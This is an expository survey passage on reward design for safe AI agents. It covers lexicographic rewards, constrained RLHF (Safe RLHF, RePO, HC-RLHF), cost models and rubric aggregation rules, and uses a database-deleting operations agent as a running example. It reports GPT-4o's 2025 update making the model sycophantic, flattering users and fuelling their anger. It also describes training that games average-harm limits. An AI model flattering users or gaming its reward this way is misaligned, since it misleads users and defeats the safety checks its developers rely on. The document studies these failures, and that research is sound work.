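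No fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ on the constrained reward can replace the limit, because none singles out the policy that moves a third of the time. With the penalty, moving is worth $1 - \lambda$ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves when $\lambda$ is below 1 and never moves when it is above 1. At exactly 1 every policy is equally good, including the one that always moves and breaks the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, likewise report that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express a larger class of problems that includes constrained ones.

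Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints. He still recommends researching single-reward methods first, because they can solve constrained problems if the training procedure keeps readjusting the weight.

Lexicographic rewards avoid the dependence on starting states and the need to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a problem with lexicographic rewards and finitely many states has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state, just as an ordinary problem does.

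| | One summed reward | Lexicographic rewards | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Independence | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| One policy is best from every start | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| The best policy may have to randomise | No | No | Yes |

However, the proof assumes that every entry of the reward is discounted over time. The safety entry in the paper's two-entry reward is not discounted, because a disaster counts equally whenever it occurs, so the theorem as stated does not cover the paper's main case. The result probably extends to runs that are certain to end, as it does for ordinary undiscounted rewards.

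### The dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. This is a bolder claim than Sutton's, although he was a co-author. In one example, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and set up a company. They acknowledged that some researchers work with several objectives, but argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of them and that methods for special cases rarely generalise.

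*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. It added that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, and that a weighted sum can also fail to select an ordinary compromise. Suppose a fast policy completes 99 tasks with a 1% risk of a deletion, a middle policy completes 65 with a 0.5% risk, and a cautious policy completes 40 with no risk. The middle policy scores higher than the cautious one only if the penalty for a deletion is below 5,000, and higher than the fast one only if the penalty is above 6,800. No penalty makes the middle policy score highest, even though a company might reasonably want it. Tossing a coin between the fast and cautious policies would give the same risk as the middle policy and slightly more work (69.5 tasks), but Szepesvári notes that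 randomised decisions are hard to explain or account for. A company might not want to tell a customer that a coin toss decided which policy handled their data.

Vamplew and colleagues also had practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. People can see which trade-off an agent made and change it later, and an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly. They compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up everything, including humanity's resources, to make paperclips.

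The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues asked what could produce intelligence, and a very intelligent agent could still trade databases for finished tasks at a fixed rate. The impossibility of scalar lexicographic rewards therefore doesn't refute their claim about intelligence, but it does limit their suggestion that scalar reward is the general formulation and the alternatives are special cases. For someone designing a reward, Vamplew and colleagues have the better argument, though the designer still needs a rule for combining the separate scores.

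### Algorithms for a strict order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of algorithms that learn such an order. In the value-based family, the agent learns a separate prediction $Q_i(s, a)$ for each reward, estimating how much of that reward it will collect in future if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. When it has to act, it first keeps only the actions that are close to the best on the top-priority reward:

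$$\Delta_1 = \{a : Q_1(s,a) \geq \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - \tau\}$$

Among these, it keeps the ones close to the best on the second reward, and so on. The tolerance $\tau$ matters because learned predictions are almost never exactly equal. Without it, tiny estimation errors in the safety prediction would decide nearly every choice.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method reaches a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, which nobody can generally know in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove only that the first reward eventually falls at most about $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below its best value. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this is 100 times the tolerance. If a deletion scores −1 on the first reward, a tolerance of 0.001 per decision can therefore add up to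 a loss of 0.1, which is a lot of risk for an objective that is supposed to have absolute priority.

The other family adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first reward until progress stops, then improves the second while holding the first near the level it reached. In practice, the algorithm runs both stages at once with different learning rates, and each update still uses a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that keep changing. Unlike a constraint, this method doesn't require the designer to know beforehand how much safety is achievable.

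The researchers compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained learning in three simulated environments, with ten runs each. In a cart-balancing task, all the lexicographic agents learned fairly safe behaviour, and the value-based one earned the most reward among the safer policies. In a large grid with dangerous squares and occasional random moves, the value-based agent was the safest of all but earned no reward. The two policy-based agents were about as safe there as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than any other method.

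The third environment was a busy road intersection, where no algorithm learned to avoid collisions any better than an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still improved at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent moves on to the second objective when the first is too hard, but it looks more like a defect when the first objective is safety. If an operations agent can't learn to avoid deleting databases, its developers would not want training to go on making it faster at everything else. The algorithms also don't keep an agent safe while it is still learning.

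### One in a million against one in ten million

An algorithm that correctly enforces absolute priority may still optimize for the wrong goal. Suppose an operations agent completes 99 tasks per session with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the database, and could reduce that chance to one in ten million by doing no useful work. A lexicographic ranking that puts avoiding deletion first requires the agent to stop working. The company would give up about 1.1 million sessions of work, or 110 million tasks, to prevent one deletion on average.

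On a real server, two courses of action almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the number of tasks completed would almost never affect the agent's choice. The agent would do useful work only when that work happened to lower the risk. If a full disk could corrupt the database, the agent might spend every session checking disks rather than sit idle.

A very large finite penalty also handles the harms that a defender could argue are bad enough to justify even this sacrifice. It doesn't require the same sacrifice to reduce a risk from one in a trillion to one in ten trillion. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves write that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where people can't trade one aim for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

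### Ignoring risks below a threshold

The objection is much weaker if the agent ignores sufficiently small differences in risk. There are several ways to do this, and each has problems.

Suppose the agent ignores differences of up to one in a million in the risk of a violation when it compares two policies. Policy A has no risk and completes 40 tasks, B has a risk of 0.8 in a million and completes 60, and C has a risk of 1.6 in a million and completes 99. B beats A and C beats B, because each completes more tasks and the difference in risk is small enough to ignore. But A beats C, because the difference in risk between them is too large to ignore. The ranking is circular, so no policy is best.

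Skalse and colleagues avoid the circle by measuring every option against the safest one available. The choice between two options then depends on which others are available. If only B and C are available, C is close enough to B in safety, and the agent chooses C because it does better on tasks. If A is also available, C is too far from the safest option, and the agent chooses B.

A fixed limit, such as treating every risk below one in a million as acceptable, has neither problem. But it is a constraint, so it breaks independence. It also gives the agent no reason to stay well below the limit, so the agent would accept a risk of 0.99 in a million to complete one extra task. Over a million sessions, a risk of one in a million per session gives a 63% chance of at least one deletion, so the limit has to cover the whole deployment to give much protection.

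### When a finite penalty gives the same ranking

A finite penalty can sometimes reproduce the strict order exactly. This requires an upper bound on what the agent can gain on the lower-priority objective, and a smallest possible step on the higher-priority one. If other rewards can differ by at most $G$ and any two unequal risks differ by at least $\delta_{\min}$, then a penalty

$$c > \frac{G}{\delta_{\min}}$$

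ranks every pair of options as the lexicographic order does. When the risks are equal, the expected penalties cancel and the tasks decide. This is the earlier threshold for chance violations, applied to every possible comparison at once.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward is the accuracy of its final answer, scored from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful material. A fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one because the bonus is too small to make up the difference. Accuracy does not always take priority among partly correct answers, however. An answer scoring 0.5 with no bonus loses to one scoring 0.3 with the full bonus, which totals 0.55. If answers could only be right or wrong, this single number would always rank them by accuracy first and use the bonus only to break ties.

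In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty for severe violations makes the lexicographically best deterministic policy optimal. There are only finitely many such policies, so their risks have a smallest nonzero difference, which the penalty can be scaled to outweigh any gain in reward. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Their impossibility result concerns a reward that must work in any environment, and across environments the difference in risk can be arbitrarily small.

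The objection about tiny risks also applies to a large penalty. If the penalty exceeds 110 million, an agent maximising the summed reward will give up 99 tasks to cut the risk of a violation from one in a million to one in ten million, as it would under the lexicographic order. With a smaller penalty, it keeps working, so avoiding violations no longer has strict priority. A designer who finds the sacrifice absurd accepts continuity, at least for databases, and needs a realistic penalty more than a new kind of reward.

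A rule that an agent must never do something is most plausible for deliberate acts. If an operations agent knows which database is live, choosing whether to delete it changes the probability of its loss by close to 1, so a penalty somewhat above the available reward is enough to deter deletion. Tiny probabilities matter again when the agent is unsure, as when a database labelled as a test copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being the live one. Refusing every such command would rule out most maintenance, so the company has to decide how much risk to accept for that work.

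## Separate models of benefit and harm, with a limit on harm

Limiting harm requires measuring it separately, and a reward model trained on overall preferences does not do this. Some developers of chat assistants therefore also train a cost model, which measures harm. They then train the assistant to maximise the reward while keeping the cost below a limit.

Researchers have mostly tried this on single answers to single prompts. For the operations agent, the cost model would score a whole session instead of an answer.

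### What a reward model loses by learning both

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied what a reward model loses when it is trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the Anthropic data on which Bai and colleagues had trained a single reward model for both aims in 2022. Starting from each of six small language models, three sizes each from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. They then tested the reward models on public benchmarks, where a model has to score the better answer above the worse ones.

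| Preferred behaviour in the test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Answering innocent requests that sound dangerous | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Following ordinary instructions (easy set) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |

Averaged over all 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models were right about 50% of the time, only slightly less often than the helpfulness-only models, at about 51%. They lost much more on safety, and when a request was dangerous, they preferred the refusal less than half the time. The harmlessness-only models were no better as general judges, since they preferred a refusal even when the request was innocent.

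Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the loss with behavioural retention, which is the mixed model's accuracy on the test items that at least one of the two specialised models got right. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks. These figures overstate the interference. The two specialised models tend to be right on different items, so together they cover nearly the whole test, and retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy on the whole test.

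They also looked for the cause inside the networks. In each specialist they identified the neurons that were most active on its own kind of data. The two specialists had about half of these neurons in common, compared with 30% in a random baseline. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one specialist lowered it by 1.2 points at most. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. The two specialists' activity tended to push accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but there was hardly any pattern on helpfulness tasks. This is decent evidence that the two aims compete for the same neurons in small models. It is untested in models the size of a commercial assistant, and in the Anthropic study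 larger models handled the mixture better.

### A restraining signal outweighed in GPT-4o

Adding a new signal to a sum can also shift the balance between aims. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

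According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

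When reward signals are added together, raising the weight of one can easily let it override another by accident. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.8 higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.14 higher overall. If their weight is 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

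OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A separate limit on harm might not have helped, because a limit can only restrain a harm that is scored, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

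### How Safe RLHF separates the two judgements

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that most later work builds on. The Peking University team started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts.

Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They then compared answers to the same prompt on helpfulness and, separately, on harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness.

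Judging helpfulness and safety separately does not come naturally. The annotators needed written guides, and only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the entry test. Once trained, they agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, a modest improvement over the 61.7% agreement when annotators gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues fitted the reward model to the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model also learns from the safe and unsafe labels. For a pair in which answer $w$ is the more harmful and $l$ the less harmful, its loss is

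$$L = -\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers. The other two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.

The labels supply the natural zero that comparisons alone lack, and a designer can then state a limit. Dai and colleagues first write the limit in its strictest form, with $C(x, y) \leq 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$ that the model might produce. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

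$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \leq 0$$

The margin $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the later rounds, when the average cost had to stay below −3.

### A multiplier that adjusts the exchange rate

Training enforces the limit through a number called the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, and alternates between two updates. One changes the policy. Leaving aside the terms that keep the model close to its starting point, each answer affects the policy roughly through the combined advantage

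$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

where $A_R$ is the advantage measured in reward and $A_C$ the advantage measured in cost. The other update changes the multiplier according to the recent average cost $\bar{C}$:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda\,(\bar{C} + d)$$

When the average is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more in the next policy update; when it is under, $\lambda$ falls. Starting from $\lambda = 1$, with the step size $\alpha = 0.04$ used in the later rounds, an average cost 2 above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.083, and an average cost 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.923.

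Each policy update therefore still uses a single sum, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with $\lambda$ as the exchange rate. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of +1, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they total 2.5 and 1.5, so training favours the harmful answer. At $\lambda = 2$ they total 1 and 3, so it favours the safe one. Unlike with an ordinary penalty, the designer chooses the limit, and $\lambda$ is adjusted during training to try to meet it. This also lets the method handle constrained problems that no fixed weight can express.

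In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new answers and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data. By the annotators' labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 points for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On that scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons.

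The new data and the added prompts account for some of this. To test the multiplier itself, the researchers compared it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above did better on one aim but worse on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. The researchers tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a fixed weight in that range might have come closer. Finding it by hand would take many training runs, though, whereas training with the multiplier adjusted its value in a single run.

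### Safe answers that compensate for harmful ones

A limit on the average cost, unlike a limit on every answer, can be met even when some answers are seriously harmful. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one badly harmful answer has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which passes a limit of 0. If the recent average were also −0.8, the multiplier would fall from 1 to about 0.97, and the next update would penalise harm slightly less despite the harmful answer.

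Training can also reduce the average without changing the harmful answer. Lowering the nine safe answers from −2 to −3 reduces the average by 0.9, the same as lowering the harmful answer from +10 to +1. The second change is more useful, but the constraint doesn't favour it, so training may instead add another warning to answers that are already harmless if that is easier to learn.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They tested a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average harm made the model no safer, because it already met that limit.

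Their remedy, called RePO, replaces $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so an answer on the safe side of the limit counts as zero however safe it is. The ten answers then average 1.0 and fail. In each training batch, safe answers affect the policy only through their reward, and unsafe ones through reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows with the average positive cost, up to a cap, and never falls. When Peng and colleagues applied RePO to the model with the misleading average, it gave fewer unsafe answers.

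They also compared complete training runs from two starting models:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers with cost at or below 0 | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
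| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The compensation is clear in the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, whose average cost was far below zero even though 23% of its answers had costs above zero. RePO achieved better figures while also improving helpfulness as measured by the reward model. It raised average reward by 1.01 for Alpaca and 0.16 for Llama, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20.

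The cost columns are partly circular, because the cost model that guided training also scored the results. GPT-4, a more independent judge that mostly evaluated answers to other prompts, rated far fewer answers safe but ranked the methods in the same order. The Llama comparison is more reliable than the Alpaca one, because for Alpaca the researchers used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already published.

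RePO removes compensation between answers but still allows some within each answer. If the multiplier has reached a cap of 10, an unsafe answer with a cost of +1 still scores higher than a harmless one when its reward is more than 10 points greater. Peng and colleagues prove that their formula is equivalent to a limit on every answer, but their proof lets the multiplier grow without bound. A language model that samples its words also gives some probability to almost any text, so it can make harmful answers very rare but can't strictly meet a limit on every possible answer.

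### Confidence in the average

Other researchers have kept the average and tried to make it more trustworthy. A training run sees only a sample of prompts, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a separate test to guard against this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, trains the model on the rest and then computes an upper bound on the true average cost from $m$ answers to the reserved prompts:

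$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

With $\delta = 0.1$, the batch of nine answers at −2 and one at +10 gives a bound of 0.86, so the model fails. But if the designer tests 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound drops to −0.65 and the model passes, even though 100 of the answers are harmful. More data make the estimate of the average more certain, but the average doesn't show that some answers are very harmful. During training, HC-RLHF adds a term for the spread of the costs to the constraint, which discourages a mixture of very safe and very harmful answers, but this term becomes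 weaker as the samples get larger.

In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta = 0.1$, Chittepu and colleagues observed no failures. This fits the guarantee but doesn't confirm it very precisely, because a method that failed 9% of the time would still complete 30 trials without a failure about one time in 17. They also trained one model with each method at each of five limits. The HC-RLHF models met all five, while the Safe RLHF models missed the two strictest.

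The guarantee assumes that users will send prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rephrase harmful requests to get past a model's training would weaken the guarantee. For the operations agent, it would similarly assume that next month's servers resemble the ones in the test.

### A limit on how often harm occurs

A chance constraint limits the proportion of cases that go badly wrong. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use one to preserve a model's safe behaviour while a developer trains it on a new task. Their method applies to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, so it involves no reward.

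They first prove that a limit on average damage only weakly limits how often serious damage occurs. If the damage to each example cannot be negative and the average must stay below $\mu$, the share of examples with damage above some threshold $\tau$ can be almost $\mu/\tau$. An average limit of 0.1 therefore allows nearly 10% of examples to have damage above 1.

In their experiments, the developer has a set of prompts with known safe answers. The damage on a prompt is how much the new training lowers the log-probability that the model gives to the safe answer. A drop of 0.1 makes the safe answer about 10% less likely. The constraint allows a drop of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts.

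In a count of violations, each example's value jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and gradient-based training cannot use a jump. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp. An undamaged example counts as 0, one exactly at the threshold counts as 1, and one with a drop of 1.0 counts as 10. Keeping the average of these values below 0.05 guarantees that no more than 5% of the examples exceed the threshold. Improvements count as 0, so they can't offset damage to other examples.

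Before each update, the algorithm checks whether the step for the new task would bring the model too close to the limit. If it would, the algorithm adds just enough correction towards safety to prevent this, using a formula to calculate the amount. So here too the model learns from one weighted sum, with a weight that changes at every step. The guarantee holds if the algorithm can measure the constraint exactly. In practice, the algorithm estimates the constraint from small batches, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety margin to absorb the error. They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier defences on three tasks and three models, in a test where half of the new training data was harmful.

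A plain limit on the frequency of violations ignores their severity, so a model can do anything in the permitted 5%. The ramp reduces this problem because a severe failure uses up much more of the allowance than a slight one.

### The argument for keeping the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also keep the limit on the average, but they remove the moving multiplier. Their objective is

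$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[C] - b,\ 0)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$ and a limit $b$ on the average cost. This looks similar to RePO's formula, but the order of operations is different. RePO removes the negative costs and then takes the average. Certifiable Safe RLHF takes the average and then removes it if it is within the limit. With $b = 0$, the ten answers average −0.8, so the penalty is zero.

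Their theorem states that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. As with a penalty in a summed reward, the penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by the violation. (If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the possible gain is $2R_{\max}$ and the penalty has to be twice as large.) With $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues instead use a moderate value chosen by experiment, and their algorithm doesn't use $R_{\max}$. The theorem also describes only the best possible policy, which training may not find, so "certifiable" overstates what the theorem establishes about the models they trained.

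They considered a limit on the harm of each answer but rejected it because they thought it would make training depend on the single worst violation, which they call "brittle". This is a fair objection to a rule that uses only the maximum, but it applies less to RePO, which averages the positive costs. One extreme score in a batch of 100 then has only a hundredth of the weight.

Their average is also stricter than the one in Safe RLHF, because their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one with a large negative score. With a limit of 0.1 on the average, fewer than 20% of answers can score above 0.5. Safe answers still dilute the harmful ones, but a designer can calculate by how much, which isn't possible with the unbounded scores in Safe RLHF.

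The rules differ most on batches with different kinds of harm. The first batch below is the familiar one, the second has many moderate violations, and the third has a single extreme one:

| Rule | Nine answers at −2, one at +10 | Five answers at −10, five at +5 | 99 answers at −2, one at +500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | Passes (−0.8) | Passes (−2.5) | Fails (3.02) |
| At most 5% of answers above 0 | Fails (10%) | Fails (50%) | Passes (1%) |
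| No answer above 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

For an agent that could delete a production database, the single extreme case matters most, and a frequency limit alone would miss it. A limit on the average of only the positive costs would catch it if the cost model scored the deletion high enough. A designer can also use an average limit and a frequency limit together, but then has a second multiplier to adjust.

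### Cost models that react to keywords

All these rules depend on the cost model, and a precise limit is of little use if the model's scores are unreliable. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the cost model correctly classified 96% of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds, when the prompts were harder.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model's scores depend too much on alarming words and too little on meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the reply says this can't be done realistically without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The model scored this reply 0.80, on the unsafe side. It also gave an unsafe score to a reply that refused to help with social engineering and called it "dangerous and unethical".

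They then tested both cost models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with innocent ones containing words that sound dangerous. On answers generated by the Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model agreed with the correct verdict 7% of the time, while their own cost model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, agreed 91% of the time.

The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to accept. In another test in the same paper, the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Peng and colleagues used a published Safe RLHF cost model on different prompts and found 91% of such answers within the limit. The different prompts may not fully explain so wide a gap, and the teams may also have converted scores into verdicts differently. The team that built the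 new cost model also wrote its training labels and ran the comparison. Human judges preferred answers from the model trained with the new cost model, though by a smaller margin, with win rates against Safe RLHF of 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness.

Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to the comparisons. When annotators compare two safe answers, they must mark one as more harmful, and training pushes its cost up. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, so Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison includes the labels of both answers, so the comparisons never outnumber the labels. Once the highest-cost safe answer reaches zero, its label pushes its cost down at least as strongly as any comparison with another safe answer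 pushes it up. Pandit and colleagues' argument does apply to a cost model whose training counts each label only once.

The two teams also disagree about whether safe/unsafe labels are enough to train a model of harm. Dai and colleagues tried using a plain safety classifier as the cost signal and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined model. A classifier separates safe answers from unsafe ones but learns little about which of two unsafe answers is worse, and the policy needs that information to improve step by step. Pandit and colleagues got good results from a classifier trained on a different, carefully selected dataset, so label quality may matter as much as the form of the loss.

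Chittepu and colleagues went to the other extreme and trained their cost model on comparisons alone, which don't determine where zero falls on the scale. Their statistical guarantee still holds for the score, but an average score below zero no longer means that the answers are on the safe side of a boundary people drew.

False alarms also affect the choice between limits. If the cost model gives a harmless answer a positive score, other answers can offset it under an average limit, but under a limit on every answer it counts as a violation. A perfectly safe model would keep failing the stricter limit until it learned to avoid whatever triggers the cost model. For example, a cost model for the operations agent that reacted to the word "delete" would penalise sessions in which the agent cleared temporary files, and perhaps those in which it reported that it had declined to delete the database.

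## Rules under which one serious failure cancels the score

A cost model lets a developer set a limit on harm, but each policy update still uses a sum, so enough helpfulness can offset harm. A designer can also change the formula that combines the scores so that one serious failure cancels the credit for everything else. Most of the experiments below use rubrics, which are checklists for judging an answer or a session. A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines its verdicts into the reward.

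### One scorecard under seven rules

Suppose a judge scores two sessions of the operations agent on four requirements. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the judge's confidence that the session met the requirement. The agent did excellent work in the fast session but also deleted the database. Its work in the slow session was mediocre but caused no damage.

| Requirement | Fast session | Slow session |
|---|---|---|
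| Tasks finished | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Report accurate | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Commands logged | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Database intact | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The usual rule is a weighted sum, here with equal weights. The alternatives all rank the slow session higher:

| Rule | How it combines the scores | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Average of the four | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.01 | 0.60 |
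| Soft minimum | Average that gives low scores far more influence | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Product | All four multiplied | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| Gate | Average, but 0 if "database intact" is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction within groups | Share of groups in which every score is at least 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | Logarithms of the four added | −4.76 | −1.58 |

The minimum depends only on the worst score, so the agent gains nothing in the fast session by finishing another task. The soft minimum gives the agent a small incentive to meet the other requirements too. It is $-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k s_i}\right)$, where $s_i$ are the $n$ scores, and it approaches the plain minimum as $k$ grows (the table uses $k = 10$). When the scores are multiplied, a score near zero on one requirement reduces how much the others add to the total.

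The conjunction puts the first two requirements in one group and the last two in another. The fast session's deletion fails the group with the database requirement, but the session still gets half the marks for its work in the other group. Good work can therefore compensate for the deletion only if it falls in a different group.

The log-sigmoid is a concave transformation, so each further improvement counts for less. It replaces a raw score $z$ that has no upper or lower bound, such as the output of a reward model, with $\log\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Raising $z$ from 3 to 10 adds only 0.05, while lowering it from −3 to −10 subtracts almost 7. A bad score can therefore subtract without limit, while improving an already good score adds very little. If the scorecard's entries are the values of $\sigma(z)$, adding the transformed scores gives the logarithm of the entries'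 product. The sum and the product rank sessions the same way, but only the sum can fall below zero.

### The risk a gate accepts

These rankings are for single sessions, but training maximises the average over many. Under a gate, a session with a deletion scores 0 and a clean one scores the number of tasks completed. A policy that completes 99 tasks and deletes the database with probability $q$ averages $99(1-q)$. It beats the cautious policy, which completes 40 tasks safely, as long as $q$ is below 59/99 (about 60%).

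A gate effectively subtracts whatever the session would otherwise have scored, which is 99 points for a productive session and almost none for one in which the agent was making no progress. A session in which the agent does nothing scores 0, as does one with a deletion, so a stuck agent has an incentive to try a dangerous command that might work. For a session that would have scored less than 50, cancelling the score is a milder penalty than subtracting 50 points.

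Setting failed sessions below zero fixes this, but again requires choosing a number. A session with a deletion would have to score −5,801 for the policy that completes 99 tasks to score lower on average than the cautious one whenever the risk of deletion exceeds 1%.

### Medical answers that scored higher and got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what a weighted sum does in training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to answer medical questions. The reward was a weighted sum over rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria.

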